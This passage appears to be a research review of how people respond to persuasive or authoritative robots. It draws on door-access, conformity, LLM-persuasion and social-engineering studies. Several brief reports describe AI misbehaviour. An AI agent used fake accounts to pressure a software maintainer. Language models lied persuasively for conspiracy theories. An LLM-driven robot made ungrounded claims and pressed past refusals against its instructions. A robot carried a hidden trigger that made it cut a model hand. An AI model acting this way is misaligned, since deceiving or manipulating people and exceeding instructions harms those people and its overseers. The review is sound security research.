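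Saunderson and Nejat call this role *formal authority*. They separate it from *real authority*, meaning control over rewards and punishments, which Pepper had to some degree in both roles. In one round, Pepper offered each participant money for correct answers, and in another it took money away for wrong ones. It was more persuasive when it offered rewards. The researchers explain this with prospect theory, according to which people tend to play safe when they stand to gain and take risks to avoid a loss. If participants thought Pepper's suggestion was a safer bet than their own estimate, they would accept it when playing for a reward and gamble on their own answer when facing a penalty. However, University of Toronto Engineering describes the reward round as coming first. If it always did, Pepper's influence may just have worn off over time.

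Saunderson and Nejat offer three possible reasons for the aversion to the robot in charge. People may not have accepted it as a legitimate authority, may have seen its behaviour as dominant, or may have felt that it threatened their autonomy. The aversion seemed stronger among men, but each role had only 16 people, so a comparison between the sexes can't be very reliable.

In a study published in 2025, 98 people in the United States watched videos of ERICA, an android with a realistic female face, confronting someone after a polite reminder had failed. The person was ignoring diet advice, smoking where it was prohibited or breaking COVID-19 guidelines. Viewers rated anger most highly as ERICA's response in the COVID-19 case and displeasure in the smoking case. They had no clear preference in the diet case, where the behaviour mainly affected the person doing it. In a further study with 100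 people, viewers said they would be more inclined to obey ERICA when it was authoritative, and more inclined to obey CommU, a small, childlike robot, when it was displeased.

Participants in both studies gave opinions about videos and did not have to obey anything themselves. They were also judging how a robot treated someone else, and a person who approves of a robot scolding a smoker may still resent being scolded by one.

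### Why the findings on authority conflict

McClurg describes the evidence on robot authority as mixed. Contrary to Saunderson and Nejat's result, people in one experiment McClurg cites were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter. In another, people worked in a team with a human and a robot and were influenced more by whichever had authority. The evidence on rewards also conflicts, with McClurg citing research in which coercive language worked better than offering a reward.

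The findings conflict partly because researchers use "authority" to mean different things, including a job title, control over money, a threatening posture and the backing of an institution. The robots' authority also usually comes from a human, as in the laboratory experiments on obedience. *Authoritative Robots* gives the example of an android built to look like a famous professor.

In Saunderson and Nejat's experiment, the helper robot worked under a human scientist who had introduced it and given it a job. The robot in charge had nobody to vouch for it. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* similarly describes the result as greater trust in a robot that assists a human authority. Participants may therefore have been responding to the human's support as well as to the robot's lower rank. To separate the two, researchers would need to test a robot that a human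 scientist had introduced as the participant's superior, and a helper robot that nobody had introduced.

Obeying the robot also meant giving up more in Toronto, where people had to abandon their own answer with money at stake, than in Sydney, where they had to take a short walk. People may put up with a bossy robot when obeying is easy and resist it when they have an opinion to defend.

A robot therefore seems to get more compliance when someone vouches for it than when it asserts its own power, which is consistent with the success of the delivery disguise at Harvard.

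### Several robots at once

People also give in to groups, even when nobody in the group has any authority. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed this in the 1950s by asking people to match the lengths of lines after hearing others in their group give an obviously wrong answer. Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated the test with robots in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018). Gizmodo reports that 60 adults each answered either alone, with three human peers or with three small Nao humanoids. In two of every three tests, all the peers gave the same wrong answer. Adults often went along with the humans but resisted the robots.

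When Vollmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with children aged seven to nine, however, the children did conform to the robots. Of the children's wrong answers, 74% matched the robots'. Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, told Digital Trends that children of this age still suspend disbelief and see a robot as "a social character", whereas adults see electronics and plastic. The children were matching lines, not opening doors, but the result is a good reason not to assume that findings from adults apply in a school or block of flats where children can let visitors in.

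Later work suggests that adults resist less when the right answer is unclear. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 adults chose which of two words better described a set of pictures. The researchers had selected pictures that both words fitted about equally well. Two Furhat robots, humanlike heads with projected faces, then gave their answers, and participants could change their own. Participants switched in 22.7% of trials when both robots disagreed with them and in less than 3% when only one did.

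Judging from the percentages, people switched in about 15 of the 66 trials in which both robots disagreed, so two or three suggestible participants could account for much of the effect. The participants were students and researchers from the building where the experiment took place, and no comparison group had human partners. Pusceddu and colleagues note that other experiments on conformity to robots have had conflicting results, and list the ambiguity of the task as one possible reason.

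Ambiguity could matter because people may conform either to fit in or because they think the others know something. In Asch's task anyone can see the right answer, so people who conform are mostly trying to fit in, and adults seem to feel little need to fit in with robots. When the answer is unclear, people can treat even a robot's opinion as evidence. The person at the door usually can't tell whether an unfamiliar robot is allowed into the building, so two robots that support each other's story might be more convincing than one. Neither of the door studies tested this.

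### Do people treat robots as they treat people?

Two theories differ on how far research on human persuasion applies to machines. According to the *media equation*, people respond to a machine with even a few human-like cues as they would to a human. According to the *threshold model of social influence*, it matters whether people believe they are dealing with a human. If a human and a machine behave equally realistically, this model predicts that people will have the same automatic reactions to both but stronger deliberate social responses to the human.

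*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest test of these ideas. It is a meta-analysis of 146 studies in which people dealt one to one with either a human or an artificial agent, such as a robot, chatbot or virtual character. The human and the agent had to play the same role and perform equally well, so that people would not favour the human just for being better at the task.

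The results use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative value means that people responded less strongly to agents than to humans.

| Response to the partner | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
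| Trust reported in questionnaires | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Aligning with the partner, including taking its advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |

Behavioural trust means accepting a risk by relying on the partner. People showed about as much of it towards agents as towards humans. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the data were about 13 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. Prosocial behaviour means voluntarily doing something to benefit the partner, such as sharing money in a *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to split a sum and the other has no say. People did much less of this for agents. They also felt less guilty towards agents and less bound by moral standards.

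The media equation correctly predicts the results for trust but not for generosity. The threshold model correctly predicts the gap in generosity, but it does not easily explain the results of the economic games. Choices in those games are deliberate by definition, yet people made similar choices whether they thought they were playing a human or a machine. The result of Asch's task is also hard to explain with the media equation, since adults yielded to humans and not to robots.

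Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that people treat a capable agent as just as useful as a human but care less about it for its own sake. This explanation fits the pooled results better than either theory, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data, so it still needs an independent test.

### What this predicts for a robot asking a favour

To hold a door for a robot, a person has to believe that letting it in is safe and be willing to help. Based on the results on trust, people should believe a robot's story about as readily as a human's, so a false claim to be making a delivery should work about as well for a robot as for a person. But based on the results on prosocial behaviour, they should be less willing to go to trouble for the robot itself than for a person.

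A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose people's willingness to help follows a bell curve, and everyone above a certain point holds the door. If 80% would hold it for a human stranger, lowering everyone's willingness by 0.65 standard deviations would leave 58% who would hold it for a robot. If 50% would hold it for the human, only 26% would hold it for the robot. By the same calculation, the 40% of staff who admitted Pepper in Ghent would correspond to about 65% admitting a human who made the same request. Nobody has tested this prediction, and the true gap may well be smaller, because holding a door is a much smaller sacrifice than giving away money.

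Carrying a delivery could reduce the robot's disadvantage. A resident who lets it in is helping the person who ordered the food, so a lack of concern for the robot should matter less. By the same reasoning, a robot asking for help for itself, for example because its battery is low, should do worse than a human in similar trouble.

People should also find it easier to refuse a machine if they feel less guilt towards it. Zhou and colleagues found that when people and their partner had opposing goals, people were more satisfied with the interaction if the partner was an agent, which may mean that disagreeing with a machine is less unpleasant. This could make a building more secure, since an employee who finds it awkward to question a stranger may find it easier to question a robot. But people who feel free to ignore a robot may also feel no duty to challenge or report it.

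These predictions apply best to someone who meets a robot alone, because Zhou and colleagues included only one-to-one interactions. Their results don't cover groups, such as those that were so willing to open the door at Harvard. Most of the studies were also single encounters in a laboratory or online, and none used an agent built on generative AI.

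## Conversation, disclosure and robots driven by language models

When someone at Harvard asked the robot whether it had card access, it only repeated its request. A *language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could have answered at once, truthfully or not. It is less clear whether answering would get a robot through more doors, because the evidence comes from robots that followed a long script, robots voiced by a hidden person, and chatbots with no body. Almost none of it involves a request for access.

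### What conversation adds to a script

A robot that can converse can respond to doubts. If someone asks who the delivery is for, it can give a name, and if they ask why it has no card, it can say the card reader rejected it. It can invent a new reason when the first one fails. It can also adapt the request to the listener, perhaps by mentioning a spill to a cleaner and a late dinner to a student.

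A robot run by a language model can make things up without an attacker prompting it. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) studied small talk with such a robot. One participant asked if it was the robot they saw when they walked past a nearby archway, and it answered, "Yes, that's likely me," without any grounds. A robot asking to be let into a building could similarly make a false claim that someone upstairs is expecting it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that an AI agent in one of its tests used fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer, so manipulative requests need not come from a human attacker.

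Language models can be convincing when they lie. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it and was free to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated those promoting the theory as more informative. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Whether a robot will invent a story may therefore depend on its model and instructions, both of which an intruder would choose.

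Conversation also gives outsiders a way to influence the robot. In *Can you be my mum?* (2025), students tried to talk a small robot into breaking its rules. They believed a language model was running it, but a script decided at random whether it gave in. The study therefore shows how people try to persuade a robot, but not how often they would succeed. Still, someone who can't hack a building's robot might try to persuade it to make a request on their behalf.

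Some evidence also suggests that free conversation adds little to a good script. Argyle (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI. All four changed political attitudes, but neither tailoring the message to the person nor letting them discuss it with the AI worked much better than a single generic message. The delivery robot at Harvard also used one generic message, and it got in about three times out of four.

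### Personal details

Personal details can make an intruder's pretext more convincing. For example, a robot that knows the name of someone's boss can claim that the boss sent it. Aroyo's *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering* describes an experiment that tested whether a robot could collect such details and then exploit the trust it had gained, first published with three colleagues in 2018. The 61 participants thought they had come to hunt for hidden eggs in a room with iCub, a child-like humanoid, but iCub unexpectedly started to chat with them before the hunt began.

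For three to five minutes, the robot asked participants about their job, their boss's name, their date and place of birth, their siblings, their partner, their pet and their Facebook username, and told some jokes in between. Most of the questions resembled those that banks and websites use to reset passwords. Most participants (92%) answered every question. On average, they rated the questions as unintrusive (2.4 out of 7) and said they would have answered a person in much the same way.

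The researchers wrote all of iCub's lines, an experimenter controlled their timing, and the script gave participants no opening to ask their own questions. Participants had also signed a consent form in a research institute, which would make most people less worried about where their answers might go. No group answered the same questions from a person or on paper, so the experiment can't show whether the robot made people more open, though the participants themselves thought it made little difference.

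Wolfert and colleagues, the Ghent team, tried something closer to free conversation. They told five participants that the task was to evaluate Pepper's conversational skills in Dutch. A researcher then claimed to have other commitments and left each participant alone with the robot. A hidden operator spoke through it. In the published sample conversation, the robot asks whether the person drove there and says it would love to cycle but has no legs. It then asks about the person's car, first car, age and place of birth. Each question follows naturally from the last answer, but several of the answers could help someone reset a password.

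The operator obtained about one personal detail a minute, while iCub's script covered at least 14 in three to five minutes, so free conversation was slower. Free conversation may be harder to recognise as an interrogation, but neither team measured suspicion in a way that would allow a comparison. The Ghent study had five participants and no human interviewer for comparison, so it shows only that the method can work. Because a person was speaking through the robot, the result is good evidence about what an intruder could do by controlling a robot remotely, and weaker evidence about what a language model could do.

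### The treasure hunt and the bet

After the questions, Aroyo's participants had 20 minutes to find five eggs and win €7.50. They could touch iCub's chest for a hint, which was always correct. Participants relied on the robot more as the game went on. When they failed to find the first egg where it had pointed, many searched elsewhere on their own, but by the fifth egg all of them went back for another hint. Aroyo sees this as growing trust. But the eggs also became harder to find and time was running out, so participants had more reason to ask for help whether or not they trusted the robot.

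The 37 people who found all five eggs then received an unannounced offer. If they found a sixth egg they would get €15, but if they failed they would lose everything. The robot added, "I think you should give it a try!" All 37 accepted, including many who had scored as strongly risk-averse on a questionnaire. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate is about 91%.

Sixteen of the 37 found the egg. At that rate the bet was worth 16/37 × €15, or about €6.50, a euro less than they already had. But they couldn't have known the odds, and a reliable guide had just helped them find five eggs, so accepting was not obviously a mistake. Some said they were simply excited to keep playing. Afterwards, 23 said that iCub had influenced their decision. On average, though, people accepted about a second before it had finished speaking. Its words also appeared on a screen, so they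 may have read the closing encouragement by then, but some would probably have accepted without it.

Again there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many people would have taken the same bet if a human or a printed card had offered it. The experiment is more useful as a model of how an attack could unfold, in which the robot first learns about people, then helps them, and then asks them to do something risky. A hijacked robot could skip the first two stages, because the people it asks may already know and trust it.

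### Persuasion by chatbots

Far more people have taken part in experiments on persuasion by chatbots than in experiments with talking robots, and the results have changed quickly. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (*g* = 0.02), although results varied widely between studies. Their search ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3, a model from 2020. Only one of the 12 comparisons measured what people did rather than what they thought or intended.

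Newer models have been more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 such conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after chatting with an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which it was. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions. The AI was still more persuasive when the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching.

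The AI's advantage seems to have come from saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners had given them more false information.

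A robot at a door has to speak, which removes much of this advantage. At about 150 words a minute, a single 294-word reply would take two minutes, much longer than most people would stand and listen. Shorter replies might still work. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, an AI told to keep its replies short used about half as many words and was not detectably less persuasive. An AI that argued without facts did much worse. But even the short version used 588 words per conversation, which would take about four minutes to say aloud.

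Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to act. After a conversation with either an AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI, so much of this gap came from donors giving larger amounts. The six-point difference is more relevant to requests such as opening a door, which people either grant or refuse.

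In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again and found that most of the opinion change had faded. This fading matters for elections but hardly at all for a robot seeking access, because the robot needs someone's agreement for only a few seconds.

Most of these participants had signed up and were being paid to talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use. For eight weeks, some of their 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points, but chatbots can't make people have such a conversation in everyday life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the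 AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects in studies have not carried over to the real world.

A robot at an entrance can start the conversation and ask outright, which gives it an advantage over the covert chatbot. But people can walk past it, which puts it at a disadvantage compared with the chatbots in paid studies. The eight-week result suggests that a hijacked robot would gain little by dropping hints to staff for weeks before making its request, although opinions on economic policy may be harder to shift than habits at work.

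### Talking to a machine

People may be less guarded when they know they are talking to a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people talked to a language model about matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to another participant. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that they saw little point in arguing with something whose position seemed fixed.

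Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* similarly reports that people were more receptive to opposing political views when they thought the message came from an AI. Five of Aroyo's participants said they felt more open with iCub because a machine can't have hidden motives or prejudices. This belief would be dangerous if a robot asked to be let in, because whoever controls the robot could have hidden motives even if the machine has none.

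A person who argues less may also ask fewer of the questions that expose a false story. But people can keep a robot out without arguing, by walking past it, as many did at Harvard and Ghent.

Disclosure helps only if it gives people the relevant information. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its influence on all 60 policy issues tested, while a label alone made little difference. A robot that asks to come in has already revealed what it wants, but it may be hiding why.

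### An attentive robot that gave wrong answers

Robots can also win trust without speaking. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search an outdoor area for cubes with a robot dog that a hidden researcher controlled. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed. Independently of its success, it either followed the students, celebrating their finds and hanging its head at their failures, or kept its distance and ignored them.

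The students then solved nine visual puzzles. For each puzzle, the dog first indicated an answer by standing next to that answer, and it was wrong on five. Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog copied its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a competent one. Students whose dog had been both incompetent and inattentive copied its wrong answers less often. Everyone had heard beforehand that the robot was still learning and might make mistakes.

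The evidence from the puzzles is fairly weak. The difference between the attentive and inattentive incompetent dogs was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). With about 20 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the competent dogs and the attentive but incompetent ones. The trust questionnaires showed the same pattern much more clearly (p < 0.001). In interviews, some students treated attention as a sign of ability; one said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is."

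This appears to conflict with the 2026 experiment, in which people trusted Pepper less after it made errors, even when it gestured and made eye contact. One possible reason is that Pepper's errors included interrupting people, which is inattentive, whereas the dog failed at a search but remained good company. If so, people might still trust a robot that listens well after it makes a mistake in its story, such as giving the wrong floor. But the dog never asked the students for anything, and they had nothing to lose by copying a puzzle answer.

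### Robots run by language models

The closest experiment to a language-model robot making requests is a small pilot. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected Pepper to a version of GPT-4. Twelve participants divided 100 Swiss francs among fictional charities, 20 lessons among school subjects and 400 grams of food among ingredients. The robot then argued for whichever option they had given least. Participants followed its suggestion in 22 of 36 cases (61%).

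Nothing real was at stake, and the robot usually asked for small changes, such as ten more francs for a charity. The 36 cases came from only 12 people, so they provide less information than cases from 36 people would. We can infer very little from the rate about how people would respond to a risky request.

The conversations are more informative. Pepper paused for about three seconds before replying, long enough for someone walking past to cover about four metres. It couldn't be interrupted, and it misheard 39% of what people said, at least in part, although it usually still replied sensibly. The team has since built a version that responds in under a second and allows interruptions, so these faults may not last. Pepper's persistence was also unpredictable. It kept pressing one person after two clear refusals, and it stopped trying to persuade two others, despite its instructions. A building's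 own robot could likewise push people harder than its owner intended.

Vonschallen and colleagues write that no earlier study had measured whether people comply with suggestions from robots driven by language models. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which such a robot asked people for access or anything else risky.

### What carries over to a door

Changing someone's opinion on a policy is different from getting them to break a rule. Arguments about policy depend on evidence, which the chatbots were good at supplying in quantity. A robot's request at a door depends on one or two claims about who it is and why it has come, which the listener usually can't check on the spot. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives people. By that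 distinction, a false delivery story is manipulation, which most of the chatbot experiments did not test.

The donation experiment is closer, since people gave up something of their own. But the money went to children, so people's lower generosity towards machines may have mattered less than if a robot had asked for a favour for itself.

Having a body can raise or lower a robot's chances of being obeyed. A robot in the room can get more compliance than one on a screen, and it is harder to ignore than a chat window. But a strange machine can put people off, as the plain robot did at Harvard, even if it talks well.

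The door studies suggest that fluent speech alone would make only a modest difference. In Ghent, a person spoke freely through Pepper, yet without a pretext the robot got in only about as often as the Harvard robot did with stock phrases. The comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a large benefit from conversation. Even if a language model had persuaded all four people who challenged Pepper, the success rate would have risen only from 40% to 60%. To raise it further, the model would also have had to stop the people who walked past.

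A robot's ability to converse would matter more where people routinely ask questions. At Harvard, the robot got in without answering the one question about its card access. A receptionist who asks all visitors whom they have come to see would stop a robot limited to three stock phrases, but might not stop one that can name an employee and explain why that person isn't answering the phone.

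## How people respond to robots already at work

Most of the robots in the experiments were unfamiliar to the people they asked, or a researcher had introduced them minutes earlier. A robot that works in a building asks the same people for help week after week, usually after the management has told them it belongs there. Studies of working robots are mostly descriptive, and few count refusals. But unlike an hour-long experiment, they can show what happens once helping a robot becomes a habit.

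### Robots that can't press the lift button

Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon University built the CoBots, wheeled robots that ran errands in an office building. They had no arms, so they couldn't press a lift button or pick anything up. The group designed them to ask for help, and used the term *symbiotic autonomy* for this arrangement in which robots do jobs for people and people help with what the robots can't do.

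*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes two weeks in which one CoBot worked on four floors for two hours every weekday. At the lift, it asked whoever was there to press the call button, tell it which lift was coming and hold the door. Once inside, it asked someone to press the button for its floor. If it waited more than five minutes, it emailed the researchers.

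The robot completed 140 tasks, 66 of which involved the lift. It spent a total of 62 minutes waiting for help with the lift, or just under a minute per lift task. People usually helped before the robot needed to send an email, and some of them had never booked it for an errand. The paper doesn't report how many people ignored the robot before someone helped, and on a busy floor the wait could be short even if ten people walked past. For building security, the wait may be more useful to know than the number of people who ignored the robot, because a robot at a door needs only one person to let it in.

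The conditions were very favourable. Emails and notices had told the occupants about the robot, and over a hundred of them had registered to use it. The people at the lift were about to press the button anyway, so helping took almost no effort. Occupants also trusted the robot with printouts, snacks, money they owed each other and USB sticks, which the Ghent researchers had used as a security risk.

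In a German study, *Now I need help!* (Liebner, Scheidig and Gross, 2019), researchers sent 20 people on an errand past a robot waiting at a closed door or a lift, without instructing them to help it. Participants spent an average of 27 seconds helping the robot through the door or 92 seconds helping it with the lift. None felt uncomfortable, although the robot was only about a metre away. The paper gives no refusal rate, and people on an errand for researchers are likely to be cooperative.

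That test was part of a government-funded project on robots that ask for help with doors and lifts. Germany's occupational safety institute, BAuA, studied how such robots should word their requests and describes its work in *Elevator use and room entry for robots involving human assistance (FRAME)*. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) covers a guide robot that also needed people to work the lift. As its title says, people helped more when the robot stated its limitations, but not when it stated its intentions, and an intruder's robot could state its limitations too.

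Newer robots need less help. The humanoid in Arlt, Reister and colleagues' *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators* presses the buttons itself and asks people for help only when something goes wrong, such as when they are standing in its way. If such robots become common, a robot that needs to be let in will seem less ordinary, and people may be quicker to question it. But BAuA expects that robots will still need people for at least some tasks.

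### How often strangers help

In *I Can't Help Myself!*, Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025) counted how often people refused a robot's request for directions. They drove the robot, which had a screen and a delivery basket, around two university buildings. In one version, the screen showed the operator's face. In the other, it showed a sound wave and the voice was robotic, so the robot seemed autonomous.

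People gave directions in 34 of 51 cases (67%) when they could see a face and in 34 of 151 (23%) when they couldn't. The 95% confidence intervals, 53% to 78% and 17% to 30%, do not overlap. But the researchers ran the two versions in separate sessions, so differences in time or place could explain part of the gap. The gap is also larger than the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues would predict. Lowering everyone's willingness by 0.65 standard deviations, the average gap in prosocial behaviour, would reduce 67% to about 41%.

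Some people offered more help than the robot had asked for, such as opening doors or walking with it to its destination. This happened in 26% of the successful interactions with a visible face and in 3% of those without one. An intruder might therefore get more help by appearing on the robot's screen, but witnesses could then describe the intruder's face.

The rate was far lower in *Peek into the `White-Box'*, the Sydney campus study in which passers-by helped a robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. Judging by the researchers' traffic counts, about 13,000 people walked past, so the robot got help roughly once per 450 people. It carried a sign saying "on delivery" but never asked for help aloud. It stopped at a puddle, and people had to bend down and look through lenses to find out what the robot needed.

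The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and left. Nine hadn't realised it needed help. Another nine understood it was in difficulty but did nothing, five of them because it was somebody else's property. One thought it would be "rude to touch it". This kind of respect could keep people from helping an intruder's robot, but also from stopping or inspecting it.

A robot that keeps asking can get help even if most people refuse. The Sydney robot got help about every half hour. If 23% of people agree and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of the first nine will agree is 1 − 0.77<sup>9</sup>, or about 90%. This assumes that nobody who refuses reports the robot, and that people agree to give directions as readily as they agree to open a door, which may not be true.

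People also help commercial delivery robots without being asked. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites observations of people in Estonia freeing robots stuck in snow, and of people in a US city who either helped stuck robots or ignored them. *An insight into humans helping Robots* reports two surveys, of 414 and 541 German speakers, in which people with a more positive attitude to robots said they were more willing to help one. A human-like appearance made no difference to their willingness. The surveys recorded only what people thought they would do, but the result for appearance agrees with the experiments in which human-like bodies had little effect on compliance.

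### When the novelty wears off

None of these studies tracked how often the same people helped the same robot over months. In the first few days of the two-week CoBot deployment, occupants followed the robot around to see how it worked, but the deployment was too short to show what happened afterwards. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) reports that the CoBots had by then travelled more than 1,200 kilometres in total. They can't have worked across several floors for years unless people kept helping, but the distance doesn't show how willingly people helped.

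Repeated requests can also make people less willing to help. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) asked 50 people when they would leave an office to help a robot at the lift. Their answers depended on how often the robot had asked that week and how recently. After one trip, 69% said they would help again within eight hours, but only 47% said so if they had found somebody at the lift who could have helped instead. The researchers therefore had the robot look for help at the lift first and take account of how often it had already asked each person. The questions were hypothetical and concerned a bigger favour than holding a door.

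The best evidence on how people respond to robots they are used to comes from Seoul. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two districts where delivery robots had been working for more than a year, long enough for the novelty to fade. The robots rarely moved aside. They sounded a horn or played a polite recorded request, and people got out of the way. People who worked on the street paid them little attention. Office workers on their way to lunch called them a nuisance, while some of those coming back patted them and said, "Oh, it's here again!"

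Stepping aside for a robot is a much smaller concession than letting it into a building, and refusing would mean standing in front of a moving machine. Still, people had come to make room for the robots without wondering who ran them. Some restaurant staff preferred loading a robot to dealing with a delivery driver, and one explained that serving people all day was tiring enough. These staff might be glad to let a robot through a door without having to talk to anyone.

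Working alongside a robot doesn't always make people friendlier to it. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) describes a study of a hospital delivery robot. According to *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the research, one worker on the post-natal ward called it "my buddy", while staff on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying because it announced its arrival at bad moments. Some staff kicked it. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, attributes the better relations on the post-natal ward to its calmer work and to a maintenance worker who was always there to load the robot. Staff on one ward might therefore be more willing to help the same robot than staff on another.

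People can reasonably stop checking a robot's requests when helping is easy. Suppose a building's robot asks an employee for help five times a day and one request in 10,000 is improper. An employee who checked every request would need, on average, about eight years of work to find an improper one. These numbers are invented, but people will learn that checking is a waste of time with any robot whose requests are nearly always proper.

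### Robots ignored, obstructed and attacked

The best-known early attack was on hitchBOT, a talking robot that couldn't move by itself and relied on strangers for lifts. Many people helped it, and it crossed Canada in 2014. In August 2015, somebody destroyed it in Philadelphia, ending its trip across the United States after two weeks.

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) defines *robot abuse* as actions against robots that resemble aggression between people. The abuse ranges from insults and blows to deliberate destruction, and is often unprovoked. In the study by Liang and colleagues, one person looked at the operator's face on the screen, swore at the robot and told it to die. The researchers also cite an earlier field trial in which people punched, kicked and slapped a robot. Children have interfered with robots by playing with their sensors, according to *Walking with Robots* (2026). Blair,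 Gregory and Foster placed a social robot in a church and note that people in public spaces often have goals that conflict with the robot's (*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, 2025).

In the studies that counted these responses, people ignored robots much more often than they attacked them. Most people walked past the robot in Sydney. Even when the robot guard told people to use another exit, between a fifth and two-fifths of them did not comply.

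People also take liberties with robots that they wouldn't take with a person. Pedestrians in Seoul fiddled with robots' antennas and casually opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. Cheon and Shin conclude that people had no shared rules about how to treat the machines. This is a security problem because an outsider could put something inside a trusted robot and have it carried into a building, without hacking the robot or asking anyone for anything.

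In an experiment in Hungary, a robot called Biscee moved by itself through the crowd at public events with a tray of sweets, and a young woman did the same job for comparison. Melitta Csepregi and colleagues published the study in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, and their university describes it in ELTE (2026). Visitors looked at the robot more often than at the woman but didn't avoid it more. The robot's tray emptied faster in every trial, partly because people often took two or more sweets at once, which they never did with the woman. The researchers suggest that people felt less pressure to be polite to a robot.

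ELTE doesn't say how many visitors took part, and a single human server can't represent people in general. The experiment also tested an offer, not a request. Still, it fits the evidence that people feel less bound by social norms with machines. Some visitors said the robot seemed pushy when it came close, though they had stepped away from it no more often than from the woman, which shows why researchers need to both watch people and question them.

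### Has a robot talked its way into a building?

None of the studies and reports discussed so far describes a confirmed case of an intruder using a robot to persuade people to let it into a building. Booth and colleagues described such a break-in as a possibility, and Postnikoff's thesis had to reinterpret experiments as attacks. The evidence consists of related events, experiments and demonstrations.

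| Case | Kind of evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| hitchBOT, 2015 | Real event | Somebody destroyed a robot that relied on strangers |
| Delivery robot at a crime scene, 2022 | Real event, known from a viral video | The robot crossed police tape |
| Door studies at Harvard and Ghent | Field experiments | People let in robots that researchers controlled |
| Kaspersky's account of the Ghent study | Security company's press release | Publicity for the same experiment, not another case |
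| Postnikoff's conference session | Demonstration | Compromised robots carried out social engineering |
| Robot with a hidden trigger, 2026 | Laboratory demonstration | The robot cut a model of a human hand |

The crime scene video comes closest to an actual intrusion. According to *Peek into the `White-Box'*, the robot hesitated at the tape and then went through, which surprised onlookers. The incident shows that a working robot can enter a place closed to the public, but nothing in that account suggests that anybody sent it there to deceive people.

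The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A robot that people ignore at the door leaves little trace, and at Harvard only one resident is known to have called the guard. A successful intrusion could look like an ordinary delivery, and a company that discovered one might not publicise it. Researchers who follow working robots are also unlikely to witness an attack, because they study robots whose operators have nothing to hide. But nobody can estimate how common these attacks are from the experiments alone, because they show only how people respond when a robot asks.

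### Taking over a robot that people already know

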